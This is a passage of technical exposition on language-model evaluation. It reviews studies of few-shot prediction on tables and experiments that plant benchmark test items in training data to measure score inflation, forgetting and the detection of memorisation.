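Logistic regression kept its accuracy in the statistical format, but it had far more training data. Any method might struggle on some of these tables with only 20 examples, so Bordt and colleagues also built an artificial task where they could give every method the same examples.

For a task with *d* columns, they drew every value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They drew a hidden list of *d* weights in the same way. To label a row **x**, they multiplied each value by its weight **z** and added up the results:

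label = 1 if *x*₁*z*₁ + *x*₂*z*₂ + … + *x*_d*z*_d ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Here are three rows with two columns and the hidden weights 0.8 and −1.5:

| X1 | X2 | Weighted sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.96 − 0.45 = 0.51 | 1 |
| −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.32 − 1.35 = −1.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.40 − 0.90 = −0.50 | 0 |

The model receives the values and labels but not the weights or sums. Neither recall nor world knowledge can help, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. The weights define a direction, which the model has to estimate. If its estimate is off by θ degrees, its accuracy on new rows is 1 − θ/180, so an error of 30 degrees gives 83%.

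With two columns and 20 examples, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about as well as logistic regression and nearest-neighbour prediction. Adding columns makes the task harder for any method, because there are more weights to estimate from the same 20 examples. But the language models' accuracy fell faster than that of the standard methods.

Bordt and colleagues then fixed the number of columns at eight and increased the number of examples. GPT-3.5 hardly improved, but GPT-4 improved steadily. With 200 examples, GPT-4 was about as accurate as nearest-neighbour prediction, though still less accurate than logistic regression. Logistic regression has an advantage because it assumes a straight boundary between the classes, which is correct for this task. Nearest-neighbour prediction makes no such assumption, so it is the fairer comparison.

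GPT-4o-mini did not improve with more examples in a similar test. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) had it predict a number that was a weighted sum of ten random inputs plus a little noise. When the inputs were normally distributed, its average error was 0.92 with 10 examples and 0.93 with 20 or 500. Always predicting the mean gave an error of 1.53, so the model seems to have learned something. But the hidden weights all lay between 0 and 1, and adding up the inputs and halving the total would typically give an error of about 0.7. The model may have learned only that the answer rises with the inputs, and not any individual weight.

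Grushina and colleagues also used random data, at seven levels of difficulty with 5 to 50 columns. Demonstrations helped significantly only at the easiest level. The harder levels also had more complicated rules, so the number of columns may not be the only reason for this difference.

The researchers also report that scores without demonstrations fell from about 0.60 to 0.52 as difficulty rose, and conclude that a dataset's complexity can predict where such predictions work. This evidence is weak, because a model given neither names nor examples has no information about a random rule. The scores were above 0.5 probably because the researchers replaced any score below 0.5 with 1 minus that score. With this change, even predicting with an arbitrary rule, such as adding up the columns, would score about 0.67 on average at the easiest level, and less with more columns.

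### Four rejected explanations for poor performance

Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 many more examples than Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 in most of their tests. They started with 19 datasets and excluded four that Claude had apparently memorised and four on which standard methods couldn't beat always guessing the most common class. That left nine real tables and two artificial ones.

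Each prompt contained 80% of a table's rows with their labels, and Claude had to label the rest. Numbers replaced the column names. Claude could write an analysis before its predictions, but had only one pass and no tools. The researchers scaled the results so that 0 means always guessing the most common class and 1 means matching the best of eight standard methods on the original data. Claude averaged 0.42.

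They then tested four possible reasons for this low score:

| Suspected cause | Experiment | Result for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move one class away from the other in five steps until they are fully separate | The score rose less than any other method's and only reached about 0.4 |
| A text file hides the columns | Include the correct answer as one of up to about 60 columns | It found and copied the answer nearly every time |
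| The numbers are too long | Round them to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No change |
| One reply needs too many answers | Split the test rows between two or four prompts | 0.41 in both cases, compared with 0.42 for a single prompt |

Garnelo and Czarnecki reject all four explanations. The experiments rule out the simplest version of each, but some narrower versions remain possible. Copying one column is much easier than combining thirty, so presenting the data as a text file could still make combining columns hard. Even the smallest prompts required roughly 8 to 35 answers, so the last experiment doesn't show how Claude would do with one row at a time.

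### Adding columns by random projection

The remaining explanation was the number of columns. To test it, Garnelo and Czarnecki used random projection to make versions of each table with different numbers of columns. Each new column is a weighted sum of all the original columns, with random weights. A table **X** with *D* columns becomes **XR**, where **R** is a *D* × *d* matrix of random numbers and *d* is the new number of columns. For example, a table of sonar signals with 60 columns had versions with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 60 columns. All methods received the same versions and the same split into training and test rows.

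This design separates the number of columns from the particular columns in a table. A version with very few columns loses some of the original information, and each added column can restore some of it, so a method that can combine columns should improve or stay level as columns are added.

The scores of the eight standard methods changed by 0 to +0.012 per added column, while Claude's fell by 0.009. On most of the tables with about 16 columns or more, Claude did no better than guessing the most common class. Only six of the 11 tables have that many columns, and two of those are artificial. The correlation between Claude's score and the number of columns was fairly weak, at −0.21, although the trend was downward on every table. The abstract gives the number of datasets as 31, but the published number of queries matches 11.

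Real tables with many columns might also be harder in other ways, so the researchers repeated the test with artificial data that started with only two columns. The classes formed patterns such as spirals, rings and checkerboards. Random projection then turned the two columns into 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. For a point with coordinates *a* and *b*, the new columns might include 0.5*a* + 0.1*b* and 0.2*a* + 0.9*b*. Any two of the new columns are normally enough to work out *a* and *b*, so the others add no information and the underlying pattern stays the same.

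The standard methods again held steady or improved, while Claude's accuracy fell rapidly. This is stronger evidence than the test by Bordt and colleagues because the extra columns here were redundant, whereas each extra column in their test had its own weight to learn.

When the tables had only two columns, Claude's predictions resembled those of methods that compare a new point with nearby examples. A Gaussian process was the closest match, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of points, and nearest-neighbour prediction agreed on 91.0%. On the main set of tables, none of 252 versions of standard methods agreed with Claude more than 64.8% of the time. Mixing in random guesses of the most common class raised the agreement by less than one percentage point, so Claude wasn't simply using a standard method and guessing more often as columns were added.

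In a separate experiment with two columns of data, Claude also had to explain its rule, and its predictions followed the true pattern in only 10 of 20 tasks.

GPT-4 classified 90% of the wines correctly from 13 unnamed columns, so the number of columns can't be the only thing that matters. On Wine, a few columns may be enough to tell the classes apart, whereas random projection spreads the information across all of them. Garnelo and Czarnecki ran the column experiments on a single language model. Garnelo also works for a company that makes a specialised model for tables, which the paper recommends, but their comparison with classical methods doesn't depend on that product.

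### World knowledge or unfamiliar input

Bordt and colleagues conclude that world knowledge accounts for much of the few-shot success on unseen tables. The drop in accuracy in the statistical format supports this, as does the models' success on new tables without any examples. But the drop doesn't measure world knowledge alone, because names can also help a model learn from the examples. A model that knows high glucose is a sign of diabetes can use the examples to find a suitable threshold. Without the names, it first has to find out which of eight columns matters. Subtracting the accuracy in the statistical format from the accuracy with names would count this help as world knowledge, even though it also requires the examples.

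The statistical format may also lower accuracy because it looks unfamiliar. When Liu and colleagues changed variable names like "X0" to names like "First_Variable", GPT-4o-mini's prediction error changed by 82% in one setting and 6% in another, although neither set of names has any meaning. Reversing the order of the examples changed the model's error by up to 69%. The new names changed Llama 3 8B's error by at most 3%.

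The unfamiliarity of the statistical format probably explains only part of the drop in accuracy. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B all lost 18 to 20 points on ACS Income, and it would be a strange coincidence if an unfamiliar format had lowered three different models' scores by nearly the same amount. The format changed the appearance of Spaceship Titanic just as much, but accuracy barely fell, as one would expect if lost meaning causes most of the drop, though this is only one table. Evaluators could test this further by giving columns invented names and ordinary-looking units, such as "torvan level (mg/l)", so that the prompt looks like any other medical table but the model has no knowledge to apply.

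None of these experiments shows how well a model can analyse a table when it can run code. Garnelo and Czarnecki excluded tools because they wanted to study the model itself, and Liu and colleagues excluded them too. A model with tools could solve the artificial task of Bordt and colleagues with three lines of Python:

```
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
model = LogisticRegression().fit(X_train, y_train)
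predictions = model.predict(X_test)
```

If a language model used a tool to run logistic regression on the examples, its accuracy would be that of logistic regression, however many columns the table had. This would be a good way to make predictions, but the learning would happen in the program, so evaluators who want to measure in-context learning have to turn the tools off.

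## Adding test data to training on purpose

In every comparison so far, the items a model had seen were not chosen at random, so GPT-4's 6-point drop on memorised tables and the developers' overlap estimates may partly reflect other differences between seen and unseen items. Researchers who train a model themselves can rule these out by adding a random selection of test items to the training data and holding out the rest.

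When the test items to plant in the training data are chosen at random, the planted and held-out items are equally hard on average. Accuracy on the held-out items is therefore a good estimate of how the model would have done on the planted items without seeing them, which is the figure missing from the earlier calculation of inflation. The estimate is too high if training on the planted items also helps with the held-out ones, as happened when Spiesberger and colleagues planted reworded problems. Researchers can check for this by training another model without any test items and comparing the two models' accuracy on the held-out items.

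Training is expensive, so the models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Most of the researchers also scored them zero-shot, without demonstrations in the prompt.

### Stored labels that a model doesn't use

Magar and Schwartz ran an early experiment of this kind with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained it on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled sentences from SST-5, a set of film reviews with five possible ratings. They included 1,000 labelled test sentences and held out another 1,000. They then trained the model further on the rating task, so the scoring was neither zero-shot nor few-shot.

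Before the further training, they hid the label after each test sentence and checked whether the model could fill it in. They measured memorisation as the difference in accuracy between seen and unseen sentences. After the further training, they measured the same difference on the task itself. They call this exploitation, which is overfitting to the benchmark.

With 200 copies of the data in the mix, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation less than 1, so the model had stored some of the labels but they barely affected its score.

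The timing of the copies also mattered. When Magar and Schwartz put them all in the last third of training, the model memorised labels but didn't exploit them. When the copies were in the first third, exploitation reached 17 points, more than the measured memorisation. The model must have stored information that the fill-in test didn't detect, which is another reason not to treat a test that finds no memorisation as proof that the data is new.

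These results don't transfer directly to models such as GPT-4. BERT is trained to predict a random 15% of the tokens it reads, so 100 copies of a label give it only about 15 chances to learn that label. A GPT-style model predicts every token, so it would have 100 chances. The training texts were also much smaller than those used for commercial models, at no more than 600 million tokens.

### Seven benchmarks in the training data

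Bordt and colleagues ran a larger experiment with GPT-style models. They combined questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag, PiQA, MMLU, WinoGrande (which of two things a sentence refers to), Social IQa (everyday social situations), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and ARC-Easy (school science). They held out 10,000 questions and inserted other random sets 4, 12, 32 or 144 times (one passage of the paper gives 36 instead of 32) at random places in ordinary web text. Each copy contained the question and its correct answer in exactly the form later used in the test.

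Many benchmark questions have near-duplicates. PiQA, for example, has two items on how to close a cabinet, one with the answer "push the door shut" and the other with "shut the door". If one were in the training data and the other in the holdout, the holdout would be contaminated, so the researchers removed such pairs. They then checked the holdout with two models. One had been trained on test questions so often that it got over 97% of them right, and the other had been trained on none. The first scored 42.2% on the holdout and the second 41.9%, so memorising thousands of questions did not measurably help the first model answer new ones.

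To score a model, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers and counted the most probable one as its choice. The prompts contained no demonstrations. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter:

| Model size | Holdout | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 32 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
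| 350 million parameters | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million parameters | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

The largest model was 15.5 points more accurate on questions it had seen four times than on the holdout. With thousands of questions in each group, chance would produce a difference of about a point. Since the questions were assigned to groups at random, the only plausible cause is the copies in the training data. This is much stronger evidence that leaked test data can raise scores than any comparison of old and new benchmarks.

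At 144 copies, all four models got 95% to 97% of the questions right, so the scores no longer showed which models were better. Their accuracy on new questions ranged from 42% to 52%. Random guessing would give about 37% on this mix, so the smallest model did little better than guessing on new questions.

If only a tenth of a benchmark's questions had leaked into the training data, with four copies of each, the largest model's overall score would rise by about 1.6 points.

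Zero-shot scores don't show how demonstrations would change the gap. They might widen it by prompting recall, or narrow it by helping the model answer new questions.

### Model size, repetition and the amount of training

Bordt and colleagues changed one factor at a time to see what determines the size of the gap. With 7 billion tokens of training text and four copies of each question, the gap was 5 points for the model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for the one with 1.6 billion. Larger models have more capacity to store individual texts. For a model with 350 million parameters trained on the same amount of text, the gap rose from 11 points with 4 copies of each question to 25 with 12, 44 with 32 and 51 with 144.

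Training on more text shrinks the gap. The recommended amount under the Chinchilla scaling law is about 20 training tokens per parameter. When the smallest model was trained on twice that amount, 12 copies produced a gap of 18 points, but at 15 times that amount the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

The decline isn't perfectly regular, since the same model had a gap of only about 15 points at a multiple of 1, but the overall trend is clear. The number of copies therefore means little on its own, because twelve copies can be a serious problem for one model and harmless for another that trained on more text.

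The effect of a single copy is harder to measure. In preliminary experiments, Bordt and colleagues often found differences of one or two points, which were within the margin of error. From the results with four copies, they estimate that one copy could raise the score of a model at a Chinchilla multiple of 1 by up to three points.

### How models forget test items

The gap shrinks with more training because models gradually lose what they stored. Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies early in a long training run of the smallest model, between Chinchilla multiples of 1 and 2, then continued with ordinary text. At a multiple of 3, the model still scored higher on every group of seen questions than on the holdout. At 7, after about 12 billion further tokens, this advantage had disappeared even for questions with 144 copies.

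The text that follows has to be new for the advantage to disappear. When the researchers instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage levelled off above zero.

One mechanism that contributes to forgetting is weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. At step *i*, the weights are multiplied by 1 − *γᵢλ*, where *γᵢ* is the learning rate (the size of the step) and *λ* is the decay setting. The share of an update from step *t*₁ that remains in the weights at step *t*₂ is therefore

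(1 − *γ*λ at step *t*₁ + 1) × (1 − *γ*λ at step *t*₁ + 2) × … × (1 − *γ*λ at step *t*₂).

For example, with a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step shrinks the existing weights by 0.003%, so about 5% of an old update remains after 100,000 steps. In tests with four weight decay settings, the model lost its advantage on seen questions faster than this calculation predicts.

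The calculation needs only the training settings, so Bordt and colleagues could apply it to models they couldn't afford to train. They estimate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B, an open model, had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They acknowledge that these estimates are rough, because early data also influences what a model learns later.

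Even if the estimates are right, they only help with test items that appear early in training and not again. Copies of a popular benchmark are scattered across the web, so if a developer shuffles the training data, some copies will appear near the end.

Large models may also forget less than the experiments suggest, because their Chinchilla multiples are often lower. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had far more opportunity to forget a leaked question than the one with 405 billion. Both trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which is a multiple of about 94 for the smaller model but less than 2 for the larger one.

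### Forgetting in larger models

Bordt and colleagues tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, by continuing its training from a point partway through the original run. They inserted four copies of every question in HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy and PiQA, then went back to ordinary text. This left no random holdout, so they used the original run as the clean comparison. The scoring was again zero-shot.

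Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points immediately after the insertion. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of this increase had disappeared. The model's accuracy no longer differed significantly from the clean model's on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy, but about 2 points of the increase remained on HellaSwag and PiQA. The model had 5.9 times as many parameters as a 1-billion-parameter version and needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same share.

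A later replication shows that a high Chinchilla multiple doesn't always remove the effect. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, a multiple of 7. One of the ten experiments in that training run repeated the benchmark test. They followed the earlier method, so the scoring was presumably zero-shot. Questions with 4 copies had an advantage of only about 1 point, compared with 15.5 for the similar-sized model at a multiple of 1. But questions with 144 copies still had an advantage of 19 points.

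This is consistent with the finding that a model can completely forget 144 copies, because in the forgetting experiment all the copies came early. Bordt and Pawelczyk by default spread their inserted data over the whole run, so their model kept seeing the questions and had little time to forget the last copies. Their replication is probably closer to what happens when a benchmark circulates widely online.

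### One copy in the Hubble models

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built Hubble, a set of open models for research on memorisation. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each came in a standard version and a "perturbed" one, whose training data also contained test items, book passages and invented biographies. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. In total, the inserted copies made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one.

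The test items came from benchmarks including PopQA (factual questions), HellaSwag, PiQA, MMLU and WinoGrande. Wei and colleagues removed inserted items that already appeared word for word elsewhere in the training data, so that the copy counts would be accurate. The main scoring was zero-shot: the models had to write an answer for PopQA, and for the other standard benchmarks the researchers checked which option the model gave the highest probability.

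In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PiQA. Each copy had a weaker effect in the models trained on 500 billion tokens, which agrees with the results of Bordt and colleagues. For the 8-billion-parameter model, these token counts are only about 0.6 and 3 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, so a commercial model of the same size trained at a much higher multiple would probably retain less from one copy.

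The perturbed models were hardly better than the standard ones on items that neither had seen. They improved slightly on PopQA and in some cases on HellaSwag, but their accuracy on unseen WinoGrande items fell. They had mostly learned particular answers rather than how to do the task.

WinoGrande provides a more revealing test because its sentences come in pairs with opposite answers. An invented pair would be:

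| Sentence | Answer |
|---|---|
| The vase didn't fit in the box because the ___ was too big. | vase |
| The vase didn't fit in the box because the ___ was too small. | box |

Wei and colleagues inserted only one sentence from each pair into the training data. The perturbed models did worse on the other sentence than on completely unseen items. They probably matched most of the sentence to its memorised twin and gave the twin's answer, much as a model might give the original answer to an altered maths problem. Evaluators could look for the same pattern in commercial models by writing twins for public test items.

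Changing the format also removed the benefit. The researchers inserted some WinoGrande items into the training data as multiple-choice questions, then tested the models on the same items in fill-in-the-blank form. Accuracy was lower than on unseen items, and it fell further with more copies. Memorised test data can therefore lower a score if the test uses a different format from the memorised version.

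Training on paraphrased MMLU questions with their answers also didn't enable the Hubble models to answer the original questions. Yang and colleagues did get a large gain from rephrased MMLU questions, but they used a more capable model and trained it on the questions at the end. The Hubble models in this test had at most 8 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and an unperturbed model of that size scored only 28% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. The Hubble result is therefore weak evidence that paraphrased leaks don't inflate the scores of capable models.

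The researchers also varied when the items appeared, using models with 1 billion parameters. Items inserted only in the first quarter of training had no measurable effect on the final model. Items inserted only in the last quarter had a stronger effect than the same number of copies spread over the whole run. Bordt and colleagues had instead found the most overfitting on questions whose copies were spread evenly. The two results may not conflict, because the copies in their experiment fell at random points, so few questions can have had all their copies near the end.

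In Hubble's limited few-shot comparison, the perturbed and standard models with 1 billion parameters scored within a point of each other on PiQA and WinoGrande when given five demonstrations. The inserted items came from the training splits of these benchmarks, so the usual test questions would have been new to both models. The comparison suggests that seeing other questions from a benchmark didn't help much, but it doesn't measure recall of the test questions.

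Wei and colleagues also used the models to test how well outsiders can detect leaked items, applying four methods that use a model's probabilities to infer whether it trained on a text. For the largest model and MMLU items, the best method scored 0.58 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) when the training data contained one copy of each item. It scored 0.73 for 4 copies and 0.94 for 16. A few copies of a test item can thus be very hard for outsiders to detect.

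### Planted maths problems

All these benchmarks except PopQA let a model choose between given answers, so it only has to rate the right one slightly higher than the others. Recalling the solution to a maths problem is harder, because the model has to reproduce a long text without departing from it. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

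Schaeffer and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters, each at a Chinchilla multiple of 1. The training data contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set of 5,000 problems and their solutions. They trained a separate model for each number of copies, so they compared different models rather than seen and held-out problems within one model. The models had to write out a solution, and a program checked the final answer. In their account of the scoring, they don't specify whether the prompts contained demonstrations.

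With up to about 10 copies of the test problems in their training data, the models did barely better than those that had seen none. Accuracy rose sharply at around 100 copies and came close to 100% with enough copies.

To find out whether the models had learned any maths, the researchers tested them on two altered versions of the problems. One reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and the other changed the numbers and therefore the answers. No model in the published results scored above 0.04% (two problems out of 5,000) on either version, even with 316 copies of the original problems in its training data. The gains on the originals must therefore have come from memorised text.

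The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 316 copies come to about 440 million, or roughly two thirds of all the tokens used to train the smallest model. For the largest model, the 100 copies at which accuracy jumped make up about 2% of the training tokens. An accidental leak would rarely be this large.

The models were also too small to solve such problems, and scored almost zero without leaked data. A larger model that can already solve half of MATH might recognise a reworded problem, or learn a method from a leaked solution and apply it to other problems. The experiment shows that memorisation alone can produce a high score, but not how much of a capable model's score comes from it.

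Even one copy of the test data clearly changed the probabilities that the models assigned to the test solutions, but it didn't enable them to write correct solutions, much as BERT stored labels that it didn't exploit. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the loss on the test solutions, which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. From the models without leaked data, they estimated the lowest loss that any amount of training on clean text could reach. Almost all the models with a single copy were below that limit, though it is an extrapolation from small models and may be wrong.

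Memorised solutions were also sensitive to sampling temperature. Heavily contaminated models could reproduce long solutions almost perfectly at temperature 0, but their accuracy fell by a factor of up to 40 at temperature 1. For the largest model with 316 copies, the same change cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. As with memorised table rows, a longer text gives sampling more chances to pick a wrong token.

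Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that raising the temperature can therefore separate memorisation from real ability. A drop in score might be a warning sign of memorisation, but a model that works out its answers can also make more mistakes at temperature 1. An evaluator would need to run the same test on new problems to see how large a drop to expect without memorisation.

Training on more fresh text weakened the effect of the copies, as in the multiple-choice experiments. The researchers also trained the finished models on MATH's separate training problems, which is similar to the extra training that commercial models receive. This lowered the test-set loss for models trained on fewer than 10 copies but raised it for models trained on more than 10, apparently because the latter forgot some of the memorised solutions. A fall in a benchmark score after such training could therefore mean that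 the model has lost memorised answers rather than ability.

### Repeated exposure in models built for tables

Some models are built only for tables. They take labelled rows as context and predict the label of a new row, so they always work from demonstrations. Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, tested whether such a model also stores rows in its weights.

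In one experiment, researchers trained a model called ConTextTab further on one table at a time, for up to 500 passes over the same rows, and held out other rows from the table for comparison. At test time, they gave the model a context in which the test row appeared once with each possible label. This context provided no evidence for one label over another, so if the further-trained model favoured the true label on its training rows more than the original model did, that suggests memorisation.

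In 8 of 10 tasks, the researchers found settings in which they could tell trained rows from held-out ones better than by guessing. The best score was 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They tried 1,128 settings and counted small differences, so some of the weaker signals may be due to chance. When they trained on several tables together and drew the rows at random, which is closer to normal practice, only one task still showed a signal. Models of this type can apparently memorise rows, but ordinary training makes this unlikely. The study measured how well one can detect trained rows, so it doesn't show how much memorisation raises accuracy.

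### Removing weights that a model uses for recitation

Researchers can also try to remove a model's memory of its training data and see which abilities get worse. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) did this with OLMo-2 models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

Their method splits some of a model's weight matrices into components and ranks them by their average curvature over a large sample of text. Curvature is roughly how sharply the model's errors increase when a component changes. The average is high for components that many texts depend on and low for those that matter only for a few memorised passages. The method then removes the low-curvature components from three layers.

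The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised passages that the larger model could complete word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous quotations, which the researchers hadn't used to choose the settings, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Type of task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
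| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93% to 99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74% to 86% |
| Arithmetic and maths | 66% to 74% |

The experiment doesn't show that about a third of the model's maths score came from memorised test problems, because the edit made the model less precise at arithmetic. Accuracy also fell sharply on a five-shot test of generated additions and subtractions with two-digit numbers, which are not items from a leaked benchmark. In a GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

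Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall depend on specialised components that few other tasks use, whether or not the model has memorised the particular items. Removing those components lowers the score either way, so the drop can show that an ability relies on some of the same weights as recitation, but not that a benchmark leaked.

Applying the edit to a model with planted test items could show whether the edit removes memorised answers or only damages arithmetic or factual recall in general. Accuracy should fall further on the planted items than on the random holdout in the first case, and by about the same amount on both in the second.
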